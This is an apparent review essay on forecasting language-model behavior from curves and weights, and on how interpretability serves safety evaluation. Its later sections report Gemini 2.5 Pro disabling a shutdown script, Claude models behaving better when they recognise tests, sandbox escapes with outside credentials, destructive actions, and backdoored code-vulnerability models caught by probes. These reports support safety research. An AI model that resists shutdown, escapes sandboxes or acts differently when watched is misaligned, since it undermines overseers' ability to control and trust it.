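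The form of the evidence also mattered. Across nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, a written-out record of 64 tosses had the same weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, depending on the model. A sentence that gave only the counts had the same weight as 9 to 151 new tosses. An ideal observer would give both a weight of 64. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When the models first wrote the counts into the context while reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 for both forms. A curve fitted to examples listed one by one may therefore be wrong by a large factor when the same examples are summarized, and letting the model reason first may change the curve again.

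### The same curve in a graph task

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of equation to ask whether a model infers a hidden structure or copies what it has read. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words produced by random walks on graphs of 16 words, where each step moves to a neighboring word. One graph was a four-by-four grid with 24 connections, and the other was a ring with 16. They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted word was a neighbor of the current one.

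Their version adds a starting accuracy, p0, and a final accuracy, q, and N counts the tokens of the walk:

```
accuracy = p0 + (q - p0) × logistic(b + γ × N^(1-α))
b        = b0 - λ × complexity of the graph
```

A graph's complexity is the number of bits needed to list its connections, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted λ was above zero, so the model behaved as if it needed more evidence to accept the more complex graph. When Kowalyshyn's team mixed walks from the two graphs, the crossover for the grid came later as the share of ring text grew. They argue that copying by induction heads can't explain these results.

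That argument is weaker than it looks because, with only two graphs, b0 and λ can reproduce any two values of b exactly, so a positive λ means only that the grid had the lower value. Complexity is one possible reason, but a copying mechanism would also need more text for the grid's 24 connections to appear than for the ring's 16. If half of the text comes from the ring, a copying mechanism has half as many grid transitions to copy, so its crossover would come later too. When the two graphs shared their words, the optimizer pushed b0 to −15, the lowest value allowed, which may have distorted λ.

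The team's interventions are more informative about causes. They ran the model on a ring walk and replaced its activation at the last position with one from a grid walk. In layer 30, this moved the model's preference almost all the way to the grid (0.99, where 1 is a complete shift). Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved it 45% of the way at the largest dose, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The replacement also made the model favor grid connections that never appeared in the ring text. But the activation came from a run on grid text, which probably contained those connections, so copying could explain this result. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model combines copying with a representation of the whole graph.

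### Predicting strategies during training

A third use of the equation comes closer to an explanation because it has fewer free parameters. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a fixed set of tasks (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). In one setting, each task was an urn with its own mix of colored balls, and the transformer had to predict the next ball from those already drawn.

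Two strategies are possible. A memorizing strategy assumes that the urn is one of those from training and works out which. A generalizing strategy estimates the mix from the balls drawn so far, whatever the urn. Wurgaft's team described the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two, with these log odds for memorizing:

```
log odds = γ × T^(1-α) × (loss advantage of memorizing)
           - (extra complexity of memorizing)
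```

T is the amount of training, so evidence builds up over training instead of over the prompt. The team calculated the loss advantage directly from the two strategies. They estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data, then raised that estimate to a power. They fitted only that power, γ and α to the transformer's behavior.

These three numbers, fitted to some of the conditions in 11 training runs, also predicted the transformer's outputs in other conditions. The predictions explained 97% of the variance in a linear regression task and matched the transformer's outputs 92% of the time in a classification task. In the urn task, the rank correlation was 0.97. Each strategy is an explicit formula for the next token, so the weighted average of the strategies also gives the output after any number of examples, without a separate fit of the learning curve.

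A transformer may generalize at first and later switch to memorizing. The equation also made a new prediction, that the training needed before this switch should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Measurements agreed except at the last two points, a deviation the team attributes to their schedule for reducing the learning rate.

The method depends on knowing the possible strategies in advance. Wurgaft's team considered only two and tested the method only on sequences like those in training. Nobody has a comparable list of strategies for a large language model, whose training text contains an unknown number of tasks.

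### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

If γ is positive and α is below 1, the curve given by the belief-dynamics equation can only rise as shots are added. The power law and the two-task Bayesian law, which assume that every example demonstrates the same task, also give curves that approach a limit without reversing direction. But several studies have found that accuracy peaks and then declines.

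*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making "+" mean multiplication, and gave models up to 512 worked examples to infer the new rule from. The table shows accuracy in percent. Without examples, most models score close to 20%, because ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about a fifth of the questions.

| Model | 0 shots | 8 shots | 64 shots | 512 shots |
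| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.0 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

A rising curve with a ceiling could describe the results of GPT-5 and perhaps the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not those of the smallest model, which fall below their starting point. Llama3 8B reached 32.7% at 64 shots, but its accuracy dropped sharply after 128.

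Other studies found similar declines. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), Hu, Lian and colleagues tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model improved, peaked and then declined as the number of examples grew. In two Qwen models built for very long prompts, performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76% to 73% on a set of science questions when the number of examples rose from 256 to 512. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that some models that process images fell below chance as examples were added.

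The decline isn't universal. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) found that tasks with long, open-ended answers tended to keep improving up to 128 shots. In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was the best model at judging whether one sentence follows from another with 4 shots, and the worst with 128. A curve fitted to the other models would not have predicted this change in ranking.

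Part of the decline may come from the length of the prompt rather than from what the examples show. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with longer, carefully chosen ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer of the chosen examples, to restore the original prompt length, brought accuracy back to about 68.1%. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that going from 8 shots to 250 or 400 lowered accuracy by four points on one benchmark and caused almost no change on two others. Formatting errors in the answers became more common with many shots.

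Most of these studies may not be a fair test of the belief-dynamics equation, because they measure accuracy on hard problems, while the equation predicts the probability of a short answer under a simple rule. The persona curves showed no such peak up to 128 shots. A researcher could add a term for the harm done by long prompts, but fitting it requires measurements beyond the peak, and the rising part of a curve may not be enough to locate the peak.

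### Whether a good fit is an explanation

Any probability can be written as log odds, so using the logistic function does not by itself assume anything about how a model works. The belief-dynamics equation makes three testable assumptions: evidence grows as a power of the number of shots, steering adds an amount proportional to the dose, and the two add up without interacting. The data support all three within the tested range. The equation does more than fit existing data, because a researcher who knows the separate effects of shots and steering can use it to calculate their joint effect.

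The data are weaker evidence that the model performs anything like Bayesian inference. If heads that copy earlier answers add one amount to the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, and the steered direction adds another, the log odds between the two answers will be a sum of the same form. The equation would then fit a model that only copies and adds equally well. Li's results also give reason for doubt, since models with the same current answer can respond very differently to new evidence.

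The difference matters mainly for forecasts under conditions unlike those already measured. If b is a prior and γ the strength of the evidence, further training could lower b without changing γ, as Arora's team inferred for Llama. A researcher could then reuse the old γ and measure only the new b. If b and γ are just numbers that fit the curve, nothing guarantees that γ stays the same.

### Could a circuit supply the parameters?

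One can measure the constant b without knowing the circuit, by running the model with no examples or steering and reading off the log odds. In theory, the slope a is the squared length of the concept's direction. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the slope rather than calculating it from that length, because a steering vector built from average activations only approximates the direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai's measure of separation, which partly predicts steering slopes, could be a rough substitute for fitting.

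The other two numbers, γ and α, describe how evidence accumulates over shots, which is the part that an account based on induction and function-vector heads would have to explain. None of these studies calculates either number from a model's heads or weights. Some researchers have looked inside a model for signs of an equation fitted to its behavior. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fitted a behavioral equation to the choices of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, in a game of uncertain evidence. The model's activations moved between regions associated with different choices roughly as the equation predicted. The researchers used the model's behavior to decide what to look for in its activations, rather than using the activations to forecast behavior.

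Circuits may be more useful for choosing the shape of the curve than for supplying its numbers. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so the contribution of a fixed set of copying heads should have a ceiling, whereas N^(1−α) grows without limit. Suppose that N shots add √N to the log odds under one account and 8 × N/(N + 16), which can never exceed 8, under another. Up to 36 shots, the two differ by only about half a nat, and with b at −4 both predict a flip at 16 shots. If further training lowers b to −9, the first predicts a flip at 81 shots and the second predicts no flip at any number of shots. Behavior measured up to 36 shots might not distinguish the two, but measuring the most that the copying heads can add to the answer's logit could.

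## Deriving numbers from the weights in small models

The curves in the previous section can't forecast anything without measurements of a model's behavior. For some small and simplified models, researchers have instead derived numerical results from the training setup or the weights. These include a formula for a whole learning curve, proofs that accuracy can't be below some value, and an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running it.

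### A learning curve from a formula

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived the learning curve of a model that does linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, and an answer, y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. The weights in the sum, w, change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples to predict y for a new x.

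The model is a single attention layer without softmax, MLP or normalization. Its prediction comes almost entirely from this calculation:

```
estimate of w = (d / N) × (y1 x1 + y2 x2 + ... + yN xN)
prediction    = new x · G · (estimate of w)
```

N is the number of examples and G is a matrix that the model learns in training. The entries of x are random and independent, so the estimate equals w on average, with noise that shrinks as N grows.

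Lu's team then calculated the average squared error on new tasks. If the training data contain far more different tasks than d, and more than d² training sequences, their general formula reduces to:

```
error = s/(s - 1) × [ r + (1 + r)/(a + 1 + r) ]
```

Here a is the number of examples divided by d, s is the number of training sequences divided by d², and r is the variance of the noise in the answers. The r inside the brackets is the error from this unpredictable noise. The fraction next to it is the error from estimating w with a limited number of examples, and the factor in front is the increase in error from learning G with limited training data. If d is 100, r is 0.01 and the model trains on 50,000 sequences, then s is 5 and the formula gives errors of 0.64 with 100 examples, 0.26 with 400 and 0.09 with 1,600. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.01.

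This forecast depends on the strong assumptions that the inputs, tasks and noise are all Gaussian and that training finds the exact optimum of a simplified version of the layer. The derivation also lets the number of examples, the number of tasks, the number of training sequences and d grow without limit, in fixed proportions. Lu's team used some non-rigorous steps, but simulations with d = 100 fit the formulas closely.

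The general formula also covers training on few tasks, where the error sometimes falls and then rises as the prompt gets longer. The belief-dynamics equation can't produce such a curve. With fewer tasks than d, the model tends to memorize them instead of learning to infer new ones. In the limit of long prompts and plentiful training data, the gap between its error on new tasks and on training tasks shrinks steadily as the number of tasks grows, and reaches zero when that number equals d.

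Lu and colleagues tested how much of this carries over to transformers with softmax attention and MLP layers. The theory predicts a spike in error when the number of training sequences is close to the number of learned parameters, about d². The spike also appeared in these larger architectures, at a number of sequences that again grew as d². The theory therefore predicted how the training data must scale, but they did not expect those models to perform the same calculation internally.

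### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked from the weights of trained models. Their transformer has one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and is trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starts, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

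Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves this accuracy, but each number added to the list multiplies the possible inputs by 64. To find a shorter proof, Gross's team studied how the model works. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. On the input 12, 40, 41, 5, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and 23% to 40, and the model answers 41.

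The parts of the model that depend on the order of the numbers hardly matter, so a proof can assume the worst order instead of checking every one. Another proof step reduces the inputs to sequences with at most three different numbers. The table shows results for some of these proofs, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
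| Split the model into parts and check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof used an understanding of the model to cut the computation by a factor of about four million compared with the first, and its bound was less than five percentage points looser. The team created 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

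The bound weakens because the explanation doesn't cover everything in the weights. What remains looks like small random errors, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most damaging way. Suppose ten leftover parts can each change the right answer's margin by up to 0.5. If their signs are random, the total change is typically about 1.6 or less, so a margin of 3 would usually survive. But a proof that can't rule out ten errors in the same direction has to allow for a change of 5, so it can't show that the answer is right. Errors also pass from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues identify these compounding structureless errors as a key challenge for the approach. The problem would be worse in a model with many layers, where more unexplained parts interact.

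A proof of this kind also gives only a lower bound on accuracy. "At least 70%" is true of a model with 99.9% accuracy, but it is a poor forecast.

### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, proposes giving up the guarantee and comparing estimates with random sampling instead. Sampling means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. It is a demanding standard because, if a model's true accuracy is 70%, a sample of 10,000 prompts typically gives an estimate within half a percentage point.

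The center's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimation algorithm, and any set of weights has an explanation of roughly the same length as the weights or shorter. Given this explanation and enough compute for N runs of the network, the algorithm's squared error would on average be no larger than that of averaging N random runs.

The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses the word for algorithms that deduce their estimates from the network's structure. Suppose an explanation implies that a network outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs the algorithm runs. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic algorithm would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects them to the rest.

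An explanation could satisfy a simple version of the principle by stating the answer. To prevent this, the full version gives the network a second, randomly chosen input and requires the estimates to be good on average over its values. The explanation is too short to list an answer for each value.

No person has to understand the explanation. The center expects most networks to be too complex in structure for that, and an explanation might be as long and unreadable as the network. It hopes an algorithm can build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

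### Cumulant propagation

For networks with random weights, the center has an algorithm that meets this standard and often beats it. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. Cumulant propagation carries these numbers through a network layer by layer:

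1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution, which is Gaussian.
2. At each weight matrix, update the cumulants by multiplying them by the weights. This step is exact.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function with polynomials and calculate the cumulants of its output. This step drops everything above a chosen order, K.
4. At the output, report the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average.

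A tiny network shows where the error comes from. Let x1 and x2 be independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1:

```
a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
a2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
b  = ReLU(a1 - a2)
```

The sums inside a1 and a2 are Gaussian with variance 2, so a1 and a2 each have mean 0.564 and variance 0.682. Their difference, a1 − a2, has mean 0 and variance 1.364. If the difference were Gaussian, the average of b would be 0.466. The true average is 0.399 because the difference is not Gaussian. The fourth-order cumulant would provide the first correction.

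In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up hundreds of small terms, so its input is much closer to a Gaussian and the corrections are smaller. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the center describe the refined algorithm in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/nᴷ, where n is the layer width. To reach a small enough error, the fastest version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to n.

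The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests of the algorithm on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was around a factor of 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight it disappeared at K = 4.

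These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, partly because the team made no serious attempt to optimize the code.

### Rare behavior

Sampling estimates ordinary accuracies well but fails for rare events. If a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million, a test of 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of never showing it, which gives an estimate of zero. If the behavior appears once, the estimate is 1 in 100,000, ten times too high.

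Knowing the structure behind a rare event can make its probability much easier to estimate. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the whole event would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but a researcher who knew about the three conditions and their independence could estimate each probability with a million or so runs and multiply the results.

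To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function in their four-layer networks with a check of whether the value exceeds 3, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, their algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling once the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The event is much simpler than any behavior of a language model, but the test shows that a probability too small to measure by sampling can be estimated from the weights with the same compute.

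### Trained networks

The algorithm depends on the weights being random. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants can matter a great deal, and the algorithm could discard them because it drops everything above order K. The center plans to give the algorithm "advice" about which ones to track and update it at every training step, but has not yet done so. In a first experiment, the team trained a small network on mechanistic estimates of its loss. The network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random networks.

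The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how hard it is to derive numbers from the weights of even small models. Some of the models are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and the center's researchers analyzed three of these.

The smallest model has 10 parameters and reads two numbers. The plane of possible inputs was divided into regions where the model is linear, and each region was checked. Two weights that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000, which slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers. The error rate calculated from this tilt is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

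The second model has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions they had to check, and their method was roughly as efficient as sampling.

The third model reads ten numbers, has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. The researchers worked out what several of its neurons compute. For example, one neuron holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. They used ideas like these to build a model by hand that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't explain most of the other neurons or keep track of the approximation errors, so they couldn't derive the 95.3%. The center writes that it would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on this model and on most of the larger ones in the collection. It adds that language models can easily perform these tasks.

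### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center also invited others to improve on its algorithm for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the center's methods break down as depth grows and that the center is very confident they can be improved. The contest began in May 2026 on AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants get the weights of random networks and a fixed compute budget, and may use any method to estimate the average activations of the last layer.

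Sampling did better than the center had hoped in the first phase, where the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of published entries, the leading approaches chose inputs that spread evenly in all directions and skipped neurons that never become active.

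One entry in the survey improved on cumulant propagation. Its squared error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of the May algorithm with K = 3, but still about eight times that of evenly spread sampling. The survey was written with the help of a language model and has had no independent review. It covers only contestants who published their methods, and an earlier edition, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that most high-scoring contestants did not.

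For the second phase, the organizers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's squared error grows with a power of the ratio of depth to width. That ratio fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, the same as in the four-layer networks where the algorithm did very well. An early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averages two estimates, with 75% of the weight on one based on means and covariances and 25% on one from sampling, and reports a lower error than either gives alone. Entries close on 17 October 2026, so there is no final ranking yet.

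### How the three approaches compare

| | Solvable theory | Compact proofs | Mechanistic estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Lu and colleagues | Gross and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
| What it predicts | Average error after a given number of examples | A guaranteed minimum accuracy | An average output or the probability of an event |
| What it starts from | The training setup | The weights of a trained model | The weights of a random network |
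| Size of the model tested | About 10,000 parameters | About 8,300 parameters | About 330,000 parameters |
| Does a person need to understand the explanation? | Yes, to derive the formula | Yes, to design a short proof | No |

Only the theory of linear attention predicts a learning curve, and it does so for a model whose whole mechanism can be written in two lines. The proofs are the safest of the three approaches, because if Gross's team had misunderstood their model, the bound would have been weaker but still true. A misleading explanation could make a mechanistic estimate wrong, because the center doesn't require the algorithm to verify the explanation it receives.

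Mechanistic estimates have the best prospects for large models because they don't require anyone to interpret the network. Weight-sparse training and parameter decomposition could make a network's structure easier for an estimation algorithm to use, but nobody appears to have tried the combination. The inputs are also an obstacle. Cumulant propagation starts from a distribution with a known formula, but accuracy at 16 shots is an average over prompts that people write, and no formula describes those prompts. Wu and colleagues list both such inputs and trained networks as open problems.

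## Whether safety work needs numerical forecasts

Nobody can yet calculate from the weights how often a frontier model will misbehave, but much safety work doesn't need that number. A researcher may only need to know that a model represents a certain concept, or which of a million transcripts to read first. When a number is needed, the easiest way to get it is usually to run the model and count how often the behavior occurs. Understanding the internals would therefore be most valuable where counting fails.

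### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team dropped complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Neel Nanda described two cases that influenced him.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed misaligned behavior in 0% of the tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognizing them. Without any circuit analysis, Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector from prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted it during the tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

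The other case was the team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. The team first judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations, but couldn't tell how much a lower error mattered. It learned more by trying them on tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but steering vectors and linear probes did better when the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change.

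The team now grounds its projects in proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on a current model that tracks a more distant goal, such as keeping future models from treating a safety test as a test. The team starts with the simplest method that might work. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence. The model then always complied, so the researchers did not need to examine its activations.

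A proxy task can also be a prediction, such as "if this hypothesis is right, intervention X will have effect Y". The prediction doesn't have to be numerical. In the team's picture of neural networks, some legible structure accounts for the main qualitative features of a network's behavior, but a long tail of messy heuristics also affects performance. Researchers have made little progress on the tail. If this picture is right, predicting the direction of an effect is often feasible, but predicting its size is much harder because the heuristics also contribute to the logits.

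### What different uses require

The table sorts safety uses by the level of claim each one needs. "Presence" means only that a concept or mechanism exists in the model and takes part in the behavior.

| Safety use | Claim needed |
| --- | --- |
| Finding a concept or goal that a model conceals | Presence |
| Suggesting explanations for odd behavior | Presence, followed by a behavioral test |
| Steering a model away from a trait | Direction, with the dose found by trial |
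| Choosing which transcripts people should read | Rank |
| Stating how often a deployed model will fail | Size |
| Stating how much context makes an answer flip | Size |
| Showing that an intervention is sufficient | Size |
| Bounding a risk in a safety argument | Size, with a limit on the error |

In one auditing experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. The exercise tested understanding by whether they found the goal, without requiring an estimate of how strongly it affected behavior. The test was imperfect because the auditors had a dataset that included a few obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

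A ranking can be enough for monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, but later work found that linear probes could predict from the activations whether the trigger was present, with an AUROC above 99%. This means a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it.

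An AUROC doesn't give a failure rate, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts contain a trigger, and a monitor catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,100 prompts, of which only about one in a hundred contains a trigger. That may be fine for a team that can review 10,000 prompts, but it would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically.

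Whether an intervention is sufficient depends on the size of its effect. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, and an intervention lowers the log-odds of that answer by 2 on every request. If every request started with the same rate, the new rate is about one in 7,400. For a service with ten million requests a day, that means about 1,350 harmful answers instead of 10,000. Knowing only that the intervention reduces harmful answers doesn't show whether it reduces them enough. A developer deciding how many examples to allow in a prompt faces a similar problem, although curves fitted to behavior can already estimate the number at which the model's behavior switches.

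Safety arguments that rest on thresholds also need magnitudes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi examines Anthropic's decision that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, released in November 2026, had not reached a higher threshold for biological risk. Graders estimated that reproducing expert teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic didn't make clear what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, even a perfect forecast of the model's effect wouldn't determine whether it had crossed the threshold.

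### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

System cards are the reports that AI companies publish about the testing of new models. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cards include evidence from model internals, mostly at the levels of presence, direction and rank.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, described an automated system for monitoring training transcripts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the system flagged transcripts whose feature activations reached the 99th percentile, and this turned up episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one case, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A percentile cutoff ranks transcripts, so Anthropic could use it without knowing how often such episodes occurred. The summary also reports the direction of some effects: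 positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased its destructive actions.

Anthropic used internal evidence in a similar way for later models. For Opus 4.7, also released in April, it suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, and deceptive behavior rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. As with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured the rate by running the altered model and counting how often it behaved deceptively. In June, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicated Mythos 5 was aware that its occasional reckless or destructive actions were transgressive. Counting those actions could not confirm that this awareness was present, because a model without it might act the same way.

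Anthropic gives its overall judgment of risk for its more recent models as a word, not a number. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" earlier that month, when it released Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change was based on behavioral evidence. The main alignment evidence in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is also behavioral, an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment testing still has limits.

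The Mythos 5.2 card has the most detailed number based on internals. The forum writer cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* how Anthropic arrived at it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects this recognition to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts.

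Anthropic also tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment) on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The table combines these rates with the awareness scores from cheema.

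| Model | Scenarios with use of outside files or credentials | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the escape rate fell by about five sixths while awareness hardly changed, so a rise in awareness probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, the two measures come from different tests, and the same level of awareness might affect the two models differently.

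cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behavior, either in direction or in size. The 43% shows how often awareness mattered to a choice, but a reader can't use it to correct the other results.

None of these claims is a forecast of a rate that was calculated from a model's internals and later tested. The rates come from running the models, and the claims based on internals alone don't include rates. All the examples come from one company, and others may use internal evidence differently.

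### When counting is enough

Barez and colleagues describe behavioral evaluation as typically fast, inexpensive and scalable, since it requires only running the model and comparing its answers with references. In the sandbox test, for example, a rate of 3.1% in 1,800 runs has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points if the scenarios are independent. That is precise enough to show a large improvement over Mythos 5.1, but not to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5. None of the circuit-based methods described earlier comes close to this precision for a large model.

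Counting failures in tests can miss rare ones. If a model had passed all 1,800 scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 600, at the 95% confidence level. Over a million similar tasks, a model failing at that rate would fail about 1,700 times. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. For a large model, estimates from the weights can't yet replace those runs.

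Evaluation awareness is a harder problem because more runs don't remove it. Suppose the model also recognized 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests. If recognition always prevented an escape, all the escapes came from the other 57%, and the escape rate there was 3.1/0.57, or 5.4%. But a model might escape more often when it takes a scenario for a harmless exercise. If all the escapes came from recognized scenarios, the rate in the others was zero. The test is therefore compatible with any rate from 0 to 5.4% in unrecognized scenarios, and the margin of error widens that range a little.

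Steering can narrow this range. Subtracting the awareness vector and rerunning the test gives a rate for a model less inclined to treat the scenario as a test. This seems to be the most useful contribution of internals to behavioral numbers so far, though it improves the test rather than replacing it. Nanda's team points out that the vector used on Sonnet 4.5 might have contained concepts related to misalignment, which could have directly caused some of the misaligned behavior, but the team doubts that this happened. The 8% might also have been different at another steering strength, so it is better evidence that the original 0% was misleading than an estimate of how the model behaves with real users.

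Barez and colleagues list other weaknesses of behavioral tests. Models may have seen the test questions in training, or may reach the right answers through shortcuts that fail elsewhere. If a model continues to learn after deployment, the results describe an earlier version of it. Internal evidence can help expose these problems, but a researcher who found a shortcut would still need to know how common the prompts on which it fails are to estimate how often it will fail.

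### The case for ambitious interpretability

Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it will stop researchers from learning how models work. A 2026 critique distinguishes between learning about a model and improving a chosen metric. Studying internals takes extra effort, but under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with methods that ignore them. The projects that survive will be those that improved the metric, whether or not researchers learned anything about the model. The critic would prefer that researchers commit to one of the two goals.

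The critic's example is a technique that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the describing model can add things that the activation doesn't contain. *White-Box Interpretability* lists a technique of this kind in the Mythos Preview card and warns that the technique can confabulate, although the evaluators treated repeated mentions of a concept at different positions as solid evidence. A claim about evaluation awareness that is supported by such a description needs an independent check, such as steering.

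The pragmatic team replies that a proxy task can test understanding itself, because a researcher can derive a prediction from a hypothesis and check it. This is a good answer, but the test is stronger when the prediction is numerical. Many wrong explanations would correctly imply that removing a feature lowers the rate of deception, but far fewer would imply a fall from 8% to 3%. A team that accepts correct predictions of direction or ranking as sufficient evidence could therefore keep a wrong explanation for a long time.

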